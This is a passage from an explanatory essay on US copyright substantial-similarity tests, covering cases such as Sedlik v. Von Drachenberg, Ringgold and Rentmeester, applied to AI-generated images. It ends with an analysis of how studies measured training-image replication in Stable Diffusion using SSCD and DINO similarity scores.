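| More discerning observer | Jury or judge | Unprotected elements, but not their original arrangement | Mostly limited to copying in fact | Possible for either side |
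| Abstraction-filtration-comparison | Judge or jury | Ideas, constrained features, public-domain material | Yes | Possible for either side |
| Extrinsic | Judge, or jury if the evidence is disputed | Unprotected elements, but not their original arrangement | Yes | Common for defendants; a plaintiff must still pass the intrinsic test |
| Intrinsic | Jury | Nothing, formally | No | Very rare for plaintiffs |

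### One pair of pictures under both procedures

Suppose a photographer waits beside a canal at dawn until a heron lands on a half-sunk shopping trolley. She shoots from just above the water, so the bird's reflection fills the lower half of the frame and the trolley's handle cuts diagonally across it. Fog hides the far bank. Later a company sells a poster made with an image generator. The poster shows the heron, trolley, reflection and diagonal handle in the same places and from the same angle, but as a cheerful cartoon with a flat orange sky. The photographer has already proved copying in fact.

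In the Second Circuit, the company could ask the judge to compare the two pictures and dismiss the case. The judge would probably apply the "more discerning observer" test. Copyright doesn't protect herons or the idea of putting one on a trolley, but the photographer chose the viewpoint and arranged the frame, and the poster reproduces those choices. The case would therefore continue, and the photographer could then ask for summary judgment.

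Our photographer would have useful precedents. In *Rogers v. Koons* (1992), Jeff Koons had turned Rogers's photograph of a couple holding puppies into a painted sculpture, adding flowers to the couple's hair and enlarging the puppies' noses. The Second Circuit upheld summary judgment for Rogers. In 2021 the same court held that Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince were substantially similar, as a matter of law, to the Lynn Goldsmith photograph he based them on. The Supreme Court later reviewed that case only on fair use. If the trial judge ruled against our photographer, the appeals judges could compare the pictures for themselves.

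In the Ninth Circuit, she would begin with the extrinsic test. Her expert could explain how she composed the photograph, and the judge might well find the arrangement similar enough to go to trial. She could hardly win without one. The Ninth Circuit has upheld summary judgment for a plaintiff under the intrinsic test when two fabric designs were "overwhelmingly identical", but a bright cartoon is not that close to a misty photograph. At trial, the jurors would have to compare the total concept and feel of the pictures. They might decide that one is melancholy and the other jolly and find for the company, and an appeals court would not review that impression.

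A Second Circuit jury could reach the same verdict, and the photographer would struggle to overturn it there too. But in New York she has a realistic chance of winning before trial, while in California she has almost none.

For many other pairs, the choice of court would matter little. She would probably lose early in both courts if the poster shared only the fog and the heron, and could win early in both if it were a near-duplicate of her photograph. The matches researchers can identify most confidently by pixel distance are mostly near-duplicates, so the choice of legal test matters more for the looser resemblances that pixel distance tends to miss.

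### Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg

The Ninth Circuit is now reconsidering its test in a case about a tattoo. In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis against a black background, with his fingers over his lips in a "Shh!" gesture. Sedlik positioned the fingers to suggest a series of musical notes, arranged Davis's hair, chose his clothes and jewellery, directed his expression and set the lighting. He has sold licences for the picture ever since.

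In 2017 Katherine Von Drachenberg, a tattoo artist known as Kat Von D, offered her friend Blake Farmer a free tattoo of Davis. Farmer supplied Sedlik's photograph as the reference. Von Drachenberg traced it on a light box, transferred the outline to his arm with a stencil, and did nearly all the shading freehand with the photograph beside her. Her shop advertised the tattoo online as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

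The trial judge denied Sedlik's motion for summary judgment because she thought a jury could reasonably disagree about both the extrinsic and the intrinsic test. At the trial in January 2024, the jurors inspected the tattoo on Farmer's arm. Von Drachenberg admitted that the main features were very similar to the photograph. She also said she had added shading and texture to the face, altered the hair to give a sense of movement, and left out the black background, Davis's clothes and the reflection of Sedlik in his eyes.

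The jury found that the tattoo, a preparatory sketch and four social media posts were not substantially similar to the photograph. Four more posts showed Von Drachenberg working with the photograph in the background. Her lawyers conceded that those posts were substantially similar, but the jury found them to be fair use.

The trial judge let the verdict stand. She inferred that the jurors must have thought Von Drachenberg copied only unprotected elements.

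On January 2, 2026, three appeals judges affirmed. They held that they could not review the denial of summary judgment after a full trial, and they declined to disturb the jury's implicit finding under the intrinsic test. Because a plaintiff must pass both tests, the judges did not need to consider the extrinsic one.

Two of the three judges thought the law had forced them to reach the wrong result. Judge Kim Wardlaw wrote that they would have found that the tattoo infringed if they had been able to decide the question themselves. Judge Johnstone wrote that the two images share the finger pose, the facial expression, the hair, the light and shadow, and the viewer's angle and distance. In his view the small differences mattered little, because a plagiarist can't excuse what he copied by pointing to how much he didn't copy.

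#### The two concurrences

Wardlaw concentrated on the conflict with the Copyright Act, which excludes concepts from protection. The judge had told jurors to compare the works' "total concept and feel" and also that copyright doesn't protect concepts, without explaining how to reconcile the two instructions. A work's "feel" may also come from unprotected elements. Wardlaw contrasted this approach with *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), in which the Supreme Court examined a telephone directory piece by piece, separated original choices from facts, and never asked how the whole directory struck an ordinary reader.

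She also worried that when works are in different media, an untrained person might notice that one image is on paper and the other on skin, and miss similarities that careful analysis would reveal. She cited an Eleventh Circuit example in which overall resemblance can mislead in the plaintiff's favour. If 90% of one work is a copy of another, but the only protected expression is in the 10% or so that the defendant did not copy, there is no infringement, though jurors may find that hard to accept. (The Eleventh Circuit put the uncopied protected part at 15%, which doesn't quite fit with its 90%.) A similarity score for a whole image can mislead in the same way.

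Johnstone complained mainly that the procedure favours defendants. A defendant can win before trial under the extrinsic test, but a plaintiff almost never can, because she must also pass the intrinsic test. Judges can also use the extrinsic test to set aside a jury's wrong finding of infringement, as a trial judge did for the singer Katy Perry in a decision the Ninth Circuit upheld. A plaintiff has no equivalent remedy if a jury wrongly finds no infringement. According to Johnstone, the Ninth Circuit has never reversed a verdict of no infringement under the intrinsic test.

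The intrinsic test may not have caused the verdict. The jurors gave a yes-or-no answer on substantial similarity for each work and did not say which test the work had failed. The trial judge's explanation was that they thought the shared elements were unprotected, which is a matter for the extrinsic test. The case does show that the intrinsic test prevented the appeals judges from finding out whether the jury had made a legal mistake.

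#### The rehearing

Sedlik asked for a rehearing in February 2026. A majority of the court's eligible active judges voted to rehear the case en banc, meaning before an enlarged panel, and Chief Judge Murguia's *Order* (2026) granted the rehearing on June 9. The order also vacated the January opinion, which therefore has no force as precedent. According to Schonauer (2026), in *Full Court Rehearing Granted Over Kat Von D's Miles Davis Tattoo*, the new panel has 11 judges.

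The en banc Ninth Circuit heard argument on September 29. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to abandon the intrinsic test. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Until it does, its earlier decisions require trial judges in the circuit to apply both the extrinsic and intrinsic tests.

### Whether to keep the intrinsic test

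Sedlik wants a single, objective test. His lawyer, William Patry, said on the podcast *Law, disrupted* that the test should require the works as a whole to be similar in protected expression. He described a version, based on Wardlaw's opinion, in which the judge would first rule on what is protectable and the jury would then compare the works. An appeals court could review the judge's ruling. Patry believes that in many cases the Constitution still entitles the parties to have a jury decide infringement itself.

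This would only partly address Johnstone's complaint about review. If the judge gave the jury a correct list of protected elements and the jury still found no similarity between the photograph and the tattoo, an appeals court would have to decide how far to defer to that finding. Patry accepts that the court needs to settle both the wording and the procedure, including whether juries should give more detailed verdicts.

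Three tattoo artists, Berg, Gomez and Plesciabuchi (2024), supported Sedlik at the earlier stage of the appeal. In *Brief of Tattoo Artists Ross C. Berg, Jonny Gomez, and Maxime Plesciabuchi*, they said the change of medium explained every difference they could see between the works. Jurors can't consider this sort of expert evidence under the intrinsic test. The Copyright Alliance (2025), also supporting Sedlik, argued that if owners with obvious claims must go through a trial, many will be unable to afford to enforce their rights.

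The film studios want to keep the test but change its wording. In a brief attached to the Motion Picture Association's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026), they suggest replacing "total concept and feel" with total "artistic effect" or "artistic impression". The studios are both plaintiffs and defendants in copyright cases, and they took neither side in the dispute over the tattoo.

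The studios' best argument is that a list of elements can miss how people experience a work as a whole. They point to two cases involving McDonald's. In *Krofft*, many individual features differed, but the jury found that McDonald's had captured the show as a whole. In a 1991 case, two Halloween masks both showed the man in the moon, but McDonald's won because one looked youthful and carefree and the other careworn and fatherly. The studios say the court decided the 1991 case by applying the intrinsic test at summary judgment. That casts doubt on Johnstone's claim that only one published opinion has departed from the rule against applying the test at that stage, although the plaintiff won in the opinion Johnstone identifies.

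The Motion Picture Association also thinks a case about a tattooed portrait is a poor one in which to rewrite a test that covers films, music and novels. The jurors saw the tattoo itself, but the appeals judges have seen only photographs of it. In the association's view, one questionable verdict does not justify discarding a test that an industry has relied on for nearly fifty years, especially when Congress could have changed it.

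New wording would remove the conflict between "concept" and the statute. It would do little about the imbalance between plaintiffs and defendants, because jurors would still give an unexplained impression without expert help. The studios took no position on the concurring judges' other main objection, which concerned how closely appeals judges should review that impression. They correctly point out that judges in the Second Circuit, which Sedlik holds up as a model, also consider "total concept and feel". Plaintiffs have an advantage in New York, as with the heron, because judges there can compare the works themselves.

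Scholars who dislike the phrase don't all support Sedlik. Both concurring judges cite a 2013 article in which Pamela Samuelson of Berkeley criticised the total concept test, but Samuelson (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Pamela Samuelson in Support of Defendants-Appellees*, asked the court to uphold the verdict. Tushnet (2024), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors in Support of Appellees*, also wanted it upheld, and defended comparing whole works, arguing that dissection can miss "the forest for the trees". Bruce Boyden, who has written that copyright scholars almost universally consider the phrase a horrible test, filed a brief with Zahr Said supporting neither party, according to IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026).

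Removing a test that plaintiffs must pass would make it easier for them to win, unless judges applied the extrinsic test more strictly in response. Owners of pictures in a training set would gain most when an output follows the composition of a photograph but changes its style or medium, because jurors are most likely to see a different "feel" in those cases. Image generators make such changes easily.

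### How jurors and courts judge similarity

All these tests assume that ordinary people react to a pair of works in roughly the same way. Boyden argues that impressions of total concept and feel vary greatly from person to person, even though lawyers talk about them as if they were properties of the works.

In a close case, the verdict could vary from jury to jury. If 55% of the population would call two pictures substantially similar, six jurors picked at random would have about a 4% chance of all starting out in agreement, on either side. Federal civil juries normally have to be unanimous, so the verdict would nearly always depend on which jurors persuaded the others. A network that computes an SSCD score, by contrast, gives the same score every time it compares the same two files.

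Impressions of similarity also depend on what people know about how the works were made. In *Judging Similarity* (2014), Shyamkrishna Balganesh, Irina Manta and Tess Wilkinson-Ryan asked lay participants to rate the similarity of pairs of images and varied the background information provided. Participants tended to see more similarity when they learned that the second creator had copied the first, or that the first had put a lot of work into the original, although neither fact changes what the images have in common.

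The effect can be written as a moving threshold. Let $s$ be the similarity a juror would see in the two pictures alone, $b$ the amount that background information adds, and $\tau$ the level at which she considers similarity substantial. She finds for the plaintiff if

$$s + b > \tau, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s > \tau - b$$

If a factfinder's threshold for infringement is 7 on a ten-point similarity scale and evidence of copying adds 1 to her rating, she will find infringement for a pair of works she would otherwise have rated 6.5.

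This effect is hard to avoid at trial, because the plaintiff must also prove copying in fact, and the same jury usually hears that evidence. In a case about a generated picture, jurors might learn that the developer had downloaded the plaintiff's photograph and used it in training. Under *Skidmore*, access can't prove substantial similarity, but jurors who know about it may still see the pictures as more similar. A judge could reduce the effect by having jurors compare the pictures before they hear how the defendant made his. An experiment with individual participants can't show how much of the effect would remain after a judge's instructions and discussion among jurors. The effect doesn't always decide the outcome. In *Sedlik*, the jurors knew that Von Drachenberg had traced the photograph, and they still found no substantial similarity.

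Court decisions are also an imperfect record of how similar is too similar. *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test* (Clark Asay, 2022) examines how courts apply the test, and Johnstone cites it for the point that denying plaintiffs summary judgment favours defendants. Two equally similar pairs of works can therefore produce different results because one case ended before trial and the other went to a jury.

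Suppose plaintiffs bring 100 cases over equally similar pairs of pictures. If judges let 70 through the extrinsic test and juries find for the plaintiff in 60% of those, plaintiffs win 42. If judges could instead grant plaintiffs summary judgment in 20 of the 70, and juries decided the other 50 at the same rate, plaintiffs would win 50, even though the pictures are no more alike. Anyone trying to work out a similarity threshold from verdicts would have to separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the procedure, and allow for the many disputes that settle without a ruling.

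## How much copying is enough, and of what

Whichever test a court applies, a judge or jury has to decide how much of the plaintiff's protected expression the defendant took. Neither the Copyright Act nor the courts have set a minimum number of words, seconds or square centimetres. Some film-makers believe in a "seven-second rule", which JD Supra's *A Copyright Fable* dismisses as a myth.

### Quantity and quality

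The Supreme Court's *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) concerned about 300 words. *The Nation*, a political magazine, had obtained the unpublished memoirs of former President Gerald Ford. It printed an article about his pardon of Richard Nixon before *Time* could publish the excerpts it had agreed to pay for. Ford's manuscript was about 200,000 words long. The article ran to 2,250 words, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Harper & Row Publishers, Inc. v. Nation Enterprises*, a summary of the case. The share that the magazine copied therefore depends on the denominator:

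$$\frac{300}{200{,}000} = 0.15\%\ \text{of the memoirs}, \qquad \frac{300}{2{,}250} \approx 13\%\ \text{of the article}$$

*The Nation* conceded that the quotations infringed unless fair use excused them, so the justices considered their length as part of that defence. The majority rejected the defence and accepted the trial judge's finding that the magazine had taken "the heart of the book", because its editor had picked the quotations from the most powerful passages about the pardon. Three justices dissented and would have allowed the quotations.

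The majority used the two percentages differently. A defendant can't excuse copying by showing that the copied material makes up only a little of his own work. But if it makes up a lot, that is evidence that the material was valuable.

Other courts have also refused to treat small amounts of copying as trivial, and *Bell v. Wilmott Storage Services* (Wardlaw, Clifton and Choe-Groves, 2021) collects several examples. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Grace Consulting* (2002), the defendant argued that it had copied only 27 of a program's 525,000 lines. The Third Circuit replied that the program could not work without the copied material. In another case, a self-help author had copied 15 sentences from a rival's 53-page book. The Eleventh Circuit didn't consider this trivial either, because he had used the sentences in the same mental exercise and for the same purpose.

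A fixed percentage threshold would treat all parts of a work as equally important, which these judges declined to do. Courts would also need a unit to count. They can count the words in a quotation or the seconds in a recording, but a picture has no obvious equivalent, because a tenth of its pixels might show empty sky or the subject's face. A defendant can also copy a plot or a composition without repeating any sentence or pixel.

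### Fragments and structure

In his *Harper & Row* dissent, Justice William Brennan described two scales for copying from a text: how closely the defendant followed the author's language and structure, and how much of that language and structure the defendant took. A defendant can be high on one scale and low on the other.

Copyright lawyers use the term "fragmented literal similarity" for exact or nearly exact copying of a small part of a work, such as the quotations from Ford. In these cases, the court considers how important that part is to the plaintiff's whole work. Lawyers use "comprehensive nonliteral similarity" for copying the overall pattern without the exact details. Brennan saw none of this second kind in *The Nation*'s article, which was about a hundredth of the length of the book and drew on scattered pages, starting with 607, 401 and 44.

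Copying of structure is harder to judge, because anyone can describe two works in terms general enough to make them sound alike. Learned Hand explained in a 1930 case about a play and a film that leaving out more and more of a play's incidents produces a series of increasingly general patterns, ending with little more than the play's theme. Copyright protection stops somewhere in that series, and Hand thought nobody would ever be able to say exactly where.

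The dispute over *Top Gun: Maverick* shows how judges handle such descriptions. In *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corp.*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) reviewed the similarities that Ehud Yonay's family had found between the film and his article about the Navy's fighter school, and set aside those that came from facts or general ideas. Both works mention that an F-14's wings can sweep back, which is true of the real aircraft. Both include a bar with a brass bell, which exists near the real school. The only dialogue they share is "fight's on", a phrase that real pilots use before an exercise. Copyright did protect Yonay's own wording, such as his comparison of the wings to an eagle's, but the film didn't use it. Miller concluded that the works were not similar in anything that copyright protects.

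The family also argued that the film had copied the article's selection and arrangement. A plaintiff can win on a combination of unprotected elements if there are enough of them, their combination is original, and the defendant's combination is substantially similar. Miller explained that filtering doesn't require a court to ignore the individual elements. Copyright doesn't protect the individual events in a plot, but a judge who disregarded them all could not see the plot. The works must still share a particular, coherent pattern, and even a long list of shared elements is not enough. The family proposed patterns such as pilots who are fierce but playful, and peaceful flights over the beach followed by sudden dogfights. Miller considered these too general for copyright to protect.

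### The de minimis threshold

Judges call very slight copying *de minimis*, after the Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. In *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television, Inc.* (1997), Judge Jon Newman distinguished several uses of the phrase. It can mean a violation so petty that nobody would normally sue, such as photocopying a cartoon for the refrigerator door. It can also mean that the defendant copied too little for the works to be substantially similar. Some defendants use it when arguing fair use, which Newman thought inappropriate.

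In Newman's case, the makers of a television comedy hung a poster of Faith Ringgold's painted quilt on the wall of a church hall. Parts of the poster appeared in nine shots of 1.86 to 4.16 seconds each, for a total of 26.75 seconds. In the longest shot, viewers could see at least 80% of the poster, slightly out of focus. Newman reasoned that the amount of copying in a visual work depends partly on "observability", which includes how long the copied work is visible and its focus, lighting, camera angle and prominence. He held that the use was not de minimis, because viewers could make out Ringgold's colourful, almost flat figures. He also noted that federal rules for public television required a fee even for background displays. The Second Circuit sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider fair use.

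Time on screen does not decide these cases. A year later, the Second Circuit ruled against Jorge Sandoval, whose photographs appear in the film *Seven* for a total of about 35.6 seconds. They were visible for longer than Ringgold's poster, but they were distant, badly lit and out of focus. An appeals court also ruled against an artist whose dental illustrations appeared behind a man in a dentist's chair in a Nextel advertisement. By the artist's count, they were on screen for 10.6 and 7.3 seconds, according to Out-Law News' *TV ad's incidental use of copyright work did not infringe*.

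Loeb & Loeb's *Gottlieb Development LLC v. Paramount Pictures* (2009) describes a similar result for a pinball machine partly hidden behind Mel Gibson and furniture. Above the Law reports another such result for graffiti that appeared in the background of an HBO series for two or three seconds. Tauber lists this emphasis on visibility among the doctrine's current points of contention.

In the Ninth Circuit, copying is de minimis if the average audience would not recognise it. In *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), Judges Graber and Silverman disagreed about whether this rule covers sound recordings. The plaintiff claimed that the producer of Madonna's "Vogue" had taken a 0.23-second horn chord from a recording 7 minutes and 46 seconds long. On the plaintiff's own evidence, the producer had raised the chord's pitch, shortened it and added other sounds. The chord appears, alone or doubled, only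 five or six times in each version of "Vogue".

Judge Susan Graber listened to the recordings and concluded, for the majority, that no reasonable jury could expect an audience to recognise the source. She declined to treat the chord as a literal fragment because of the alterations. Judge Barry Silverman dissented, preferring the Sixth Circuit's rule that anyone who samples a recording needs a licence, however short the sample. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, as Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone* notes, but the disagreement concerns only sound recordings, not pictures.

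A complete copy can't be de minimis in the Ninth Circuit, even if almost nobody sees it. Richard Bell's photograph of the Indianapolis skyline was on a travel website's server, but people could reach it only by entering its exact address or running a reverse image search. The website's owner, Wilmott, didn't know it was there, and there was no evidence that anyone but Bell had looked at it. The trial judge dismissed the matter as a technical violation. The Ninth Circuit reversed, because the de minimis principle concerns how much of a work the defendant copied and does not excuse a minor use of a full copy. By the same reasoning, a generated near-copy of a whole photograph would not be de minimis merely because one user saw it once.

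| Case | What the defendant copied | Share of the plaintiff's work | Ruling on the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dun & Bradstreet* | 27 lines of code | 0.005% | Not de minimis |
| *VMG Salsoul* | A horn chord of 0.23 seconds, altered | 0.05% of the running time | De minimis |
| *Harper & Row* | About 300 words | 0.15% | Weighed against fair use; infringement otherwise conceded |
| *Ringgold* | A poster on a film set | At least 80% in the longest shot | Not de minimis |
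| *Bell* | A whole photograph | 100% | Cannot be de minimis |

The horn chord made up about ten times as large a share of the plaintiff's work as the lines of code did, but only the code was more than trivial copying, so no percentage threshold could give the correct result in both cases.

### Thin and broad protection

How much similarity a plaintiff must show also depends on how much choice she had in making the work. In *Mattel v. MGA* (2010), a dispute over Bratz dolls, the Ninth Circuit said that there are only a few ways to paint a red bouncy ball on a blank canvas, but "gazillions" of ways to make a film about an alien attack. If the range of choices is narrow, the work has "thin" protection, and a copy infringes only if it is "virtually identical". Works with a wide range of choices have broad protection, so substantial similarity is enough.

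The judges applied both standards to the same product. They gave the designer's sketches broad protection because he could have drawn a fashionable young woman in many ways. The sculpted model for the doll's body got only thin protection, because fashion dolls normally have exaggerated features and a sculptor can exaggerate them only so far before the doll looks grotesque.

Nature and the material can also narrow an artist's choices. In *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), a glass artist wanted to stop a rival from making sculptures of jellyfish inside clear glass. The Ninth Circuit held that he could not own the bright colours, the upright position or the glass surround, since these follow from the animal, the medium or the idea. He had thin protection for the rest, such as the curl of particular tentacles and the shape of a particular jellyfish's bell.

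Copyright protection for photographs ranges from thin to broad. A photographer owns only her combination of elements, so in *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018) Judge Paul Watford compared a photograph to a factual directory, whose author can protect an original selection and arrangement of facts but not the facts themselves.

Nike argued that all photographs should therefore have the thin protection that directories have. The court rejected this and contrasted Rentmeester's photograph with those in *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits* (2003). A photographer had taken advertising pictures of Skyy's vodka bottle, and Skyy later used similar pictures by others. There are few ways to take an acceptable product shot of a bottle, so subtle differences in lighting, angle and background were enough for Skyy to win. Rentmeester had been free to choose almost everything in his photograph, so it had broad protection.

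He lost anyway because, according to Courthouse News, the court found that "no ordinary observer" would be inclined to overlook the differences between the two pictures. Broad protection reduces the similarity a plaintiff must show, but the similarity must still be in the expression, not just the idea.

### Characters and style

Copyright can protect a character separately from any one picture of it. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), Mark Towle built and sold full-size replicas of the Batmobile from the 1966 television series and the 1989 film. The Ninth Circuit held that the car was itself a protected character. To qualify, a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character whenever it appears, and be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression. The Batmobile's design changed over the years, but the car remained a high-tech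 crime-fighting vehicle with bat-like features.

Many characters fail this test. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit refused to protect the Moodsters, colour-coded characters that each represent an emotion. Their creator couldn't own the idea of matching colours to emotions, and she had changed their names and appearance from one version to the next. General personality traits don't help either. In *Yonay*, Miller rejected a claim based on pilots who were confident, competitive and good-humoured.

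An artist's style has no comparable protection. In 1972 a federal judge in Illinois gave the example of a Cubist portrait of three women by Picasso. Another artist may also paint three women in a Cubist style, as long as he does not substantially copy what is specific to Picasso's picture.

A shared style can strengthen a case if the defendant also copied other things. In 1987 a federal judge in New York ruled for the artist Saul Steinberg, who had drawn a famous *New Yorker* cover with Manhattan in the foreground and the rest of the world shrunk behind it. The poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* showed the view in the opposite direction, but its artist had followed Steinberg's composition and many details of his buildings. The judge thought the similar style was significant because style is one ingredient of expression.

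### Four generated pictures

Suppose a company sells four posters made with an image generator. In each case the plaintiff has proved copying in fact, and the company doesn't claim fair use.

The first poster is a nearly exact copy of a stock photograph of a white mug on a white background. The photographer has no rights in the mug's design or in the usual technique of centring a product under soft light. At most he has thin protection for his particular combination of angle, shadows and highlights. The poster is probably close enough to count as virtually identical, so a court would probably find infringement. The company's best argument would be that the photograph isn't original. In 2008 the Tenth Circuit denied protection to digital models of Toyota cars because the models only reproduced the cars' shapes. If the poster showed the handle at a slightly different angle and the shadow on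 the other side, the photographer would probably lose, though a casual viewer might not notice the changes.

A poster of a famous cartoon character riding a bicycle would probably infringe even if the character's owner had never drawn that pose, because the owner has rights in the character's distinctive face, proportions and costume, which are the same in every pose. By contrast, Nike escaped liability partly because Rentmeester had no rights in Michael Jordan's appearance and could rely only on how he had photographed him. The poster's maker might win if it had used only a version of the character old enough to be in the public domain. For example, the copyright in Mickey Mouse's 1928 films expired at the start of 2024, but Disney can still have rights in features it added later.

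The third poster shows a new living room, but the grey sofa in the background matches one in a furniture advertisement. Somepalli and colleagues would count this as replication, since the generated picture contains the same object. The sofa's designer would probably have no copyright claim, because a plain sofa has no features that would qualify as artworks by themselves. Under the test the Supreme Court set in *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), copyright does not cover any other part of a useful article's shape.

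The photographer who took the advertising photograph has a better argument, because the company literally copied part of it. The court would consider how important that part was to his photograph, and the sofa's small share of the poster would be no excuse in itself. But the company would probably win, because a small, slightly blurred sofa may show very little of what the photographer contributed, such as his lighting.

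The result could change if the sofa had an original printed fabric. The fabric's designer could argue, as Ringgold did, that viewers can see her work in the background. A court couldn't use time on screen to assess a still picture, because people can look at it for as long as they like. It would have to rely on the fabric's size, focus and prominence. A large, sharp pattern would probably infringe.

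The last poster has the heavy outlines, flat colours and sad faces of a living painter's work, but shows a scene she never painted. Her rights cover her individual paintings, not the style they share. A judge would probably dismiss her claim unless she could point to a specific painting whose composition or details appear in the poster. A poster that followed one of her compositions as closely as the film poster followed Steinberg's would probably infringe.

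Overall visual closeness would therefore be a poor guide to these results. The comparison a court makes can be written as

$$s_p(x,w) \ge r(w)$$

where $s_p(x,w)$ is the similarity between the accused picture $x$ and the protected expression in the work $w$, and $r(w)$ is the similarity required for that work. Courts don't use numbers for either quantity, but invented ones show how the rule operates. Suppose one generated picture resembles the mug photograph, and another resembles the photograph of the heron on the shopping trolley described earlier. Each scores 0.85 for similarity in protected expression. If thin protection requires 0.98 and broad protection requires 0.6, only the picture of the heron infringes.

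The left side of the inequality can also differ for two pictures that look equally close to their sources, because one may share mostly facts and stock elements while the other shares original choices. The cartoon character on its bicycle might look much less like any single earlier drawing than a legally re-shot photograph of a mug looks like the stock photograph. A cut-off for overall closeness low enough to flag the cartoon would then also flag the legal mug photograph.

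## How replication was measured in Stable Diffusion

Measuring how often an image generator copies requires a cut-off for similarity, though no single cut-off would reproduce the legal results above. Most published figures for Stable Diffusion come from three papers that appeared between December 2022 and May 2023. In two of them, a group at the University of Maryland and New York University looked for outputs that reuse something from a training image, and reported rates of 1.88% and 1.2%. In the third, a team from Google, DeepMind and three universities counted only near-identical copies of whole images, and journalists converted the result to a rate of about 0.03%.

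### Choosing a detector

In December 2022, Somepalli and colleagues counted copied objects as replication and needed a detector to find them. They excluded similar style, which they considered too subjective and not usually an infringement.

No collection of test images existed for this kind of copying, so the researchers made five. For one, they pasted squares from one photograph into another. For two more, they kept part of a photograph and had a diffusion model paint the rest. For the other two, they cut out an object or a background, altered it, and pasted it into an unrelated picture. They then tested ten networks on these five collections and on five existing ones, some of which show the same building or toy from different viewpoints.

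Each network ranked images by their similarity to a given picture and received a score out of 100, which was higher when the true matches were nearer the top. Three networks had nearly equal average scores, and one of them, SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), did best overall on the manufactured copies. On the two collections of cut-out objects, SSCD scored 67 and 66, while no other network scored above 46. Those collections come closest to the researchers' definition of replication, so even the best detector must have missed much of the replication they were looking for.

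Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues built SSCD at Meta for content moderation (*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, 2022). Once a moderator has judged a picture, the company wants to recognise later uploads of it, even if someone has cropped it or written on it. The researchers altered images by cropping, blurring, changing colours, and adding text and emoji, then trained the network to give versions of the same image similar lists of numbers and different images dissimilar ones. They also blended and spliced some images to imitate partial copies.

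The finished network turns a picture $x$ into a list of 512 numbers, $f(x)$, which one can treat as an arrow of length 1. The SSCD score of two pictures is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between their arrows:

$$s(x,t) = f(x)\cdot f(t) = \cos\theta$$

Identical pictures score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0.

Pizzi and colleagues meant the score to produce a shortlist for a slower method to check. They warn that it may flag two different photographs of the same landmark as copies. In copyright terms, that would mistake two independent works for an original and its copy. They also warn that a single score for the whole image often misses copied material that fills only a small part of a composite image.

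Part of this weakness comes from the triangle inequality, which is behind the earlier example of a generated picture with a copied car and a copied tree:

$$d(\text{car},\text{tree}) \le d(\text{generated},\text{car}) + d(\text{generated},\text{tree})$$

The same geometry limits the score of a collage. If a collage is equally similar to $k$ photographs that all score 0 with one another, its score with each can't exceed $1/\sqrt{k}$. This limit is 0.71 for two photographs, 0.5 for four and 0.45 for five, so a collage of five could stay below a threshold of 0.5 with each source.

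Somepalli and colleagues made their piece-by-piece comparison with DINO, a general-purpose image network, and called it the split-product. DINO divides a picture into small squares and produces a list of numbers, $f_j(x)$, for each square $j$. The split-product compares squares in the same position in the two pictures and keeps the highest result:

$$s_{\text{split}}(x,t) = \max_j \; f_j(x)\cdot f_j(t)$$

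A generated picture can now match the car photograph in one square and the tree photograph in another, even if the two photographs don't match each other. In practice, DINO and SSCD often flagged the same outputs from Stable Diffusion, but DINO returned looser matches. For one picture of a dress, SSCD's ten best matches were all identical copies of one training image, while DINO's were more varied. The researchers used SSCD scores for their count.

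### Captions from the training data

The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4. They drew 9,000 captions at random from a subset of 12 million LAION images filtered for visual quality, and generated one picture from each caption. They then compared each picture with all 12 million images and recorded the similarity score of its best match. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, had a best match that scored above 0.5.

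Some of these pictures reproduce a whole room from a training image and change only the painting on the wall. Others reuse just a background. A particular sofa from LAION appeared in about 20% of the pictures when the prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print". A caption naming Van Gogh's café terrace produced a picture that matched a jigsaw puzzle of the painting. That match counts towards the 1.88%, although the painting has long been out of copyright.

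None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption was used as the prompt. The researchers would have found no copying if they had compared each picture only with that image.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.5 by looking at examples. Above it, they saw "a significant amount of copying", but they did not report how many of the 170 pictures they judged to be copies. The 1.88% is therefore the share of the 9,000 outputs that scored above 0.5, and the share that were actual copies could be higher or lower.

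There are reasons to think some of the 170 are not copies. When the same researchers tested a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, no output scored above 0.65. They checked the highest-scoring outputs by hand and found close resemblances but no exact copies. The highest scores were for theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas, which look much alike in any photograph.

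Meta's notes for users of its code, *sscd copy detection*, also suggest a stricter threshold. With one version of the network, 90% of the pairs scoring above 0.75 in a test collection were copies. That figure depends on how common copies are, and a fifth of the pictures submitted for matching in that collection were copies. If one picture in a hundred were a copy and the detector made errors at the same rates, about 27% of the pictures scoring above the threshold would be copies.

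A better way to set a threshold is to measure how high images score when they are not copies, but the result depends on which images are compared. Majhi and Bagchi tried ranking each image's score against scores for random images. This wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 images that the model had not memorized. A generated lighthouse is bound to look more like a photograph of a lighthouse than like a random photograph, even if the model copied nothing.

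Somepalli and colleagues searched less than 0.6% of the model's training images. They found, for example, that the model could reproduce Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not in the 12 million images they searched. They concluded that their results systematically underestimate replication. But they also thought that captions from LAION might produce more copies than other prompts, because some contain phrases closely tied to memorized images. They had no sample of typical prompts to correct for this.

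These uncertainties matter more than sampling error. With 170 matches in 9,000 pictures, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.3 percentage points.

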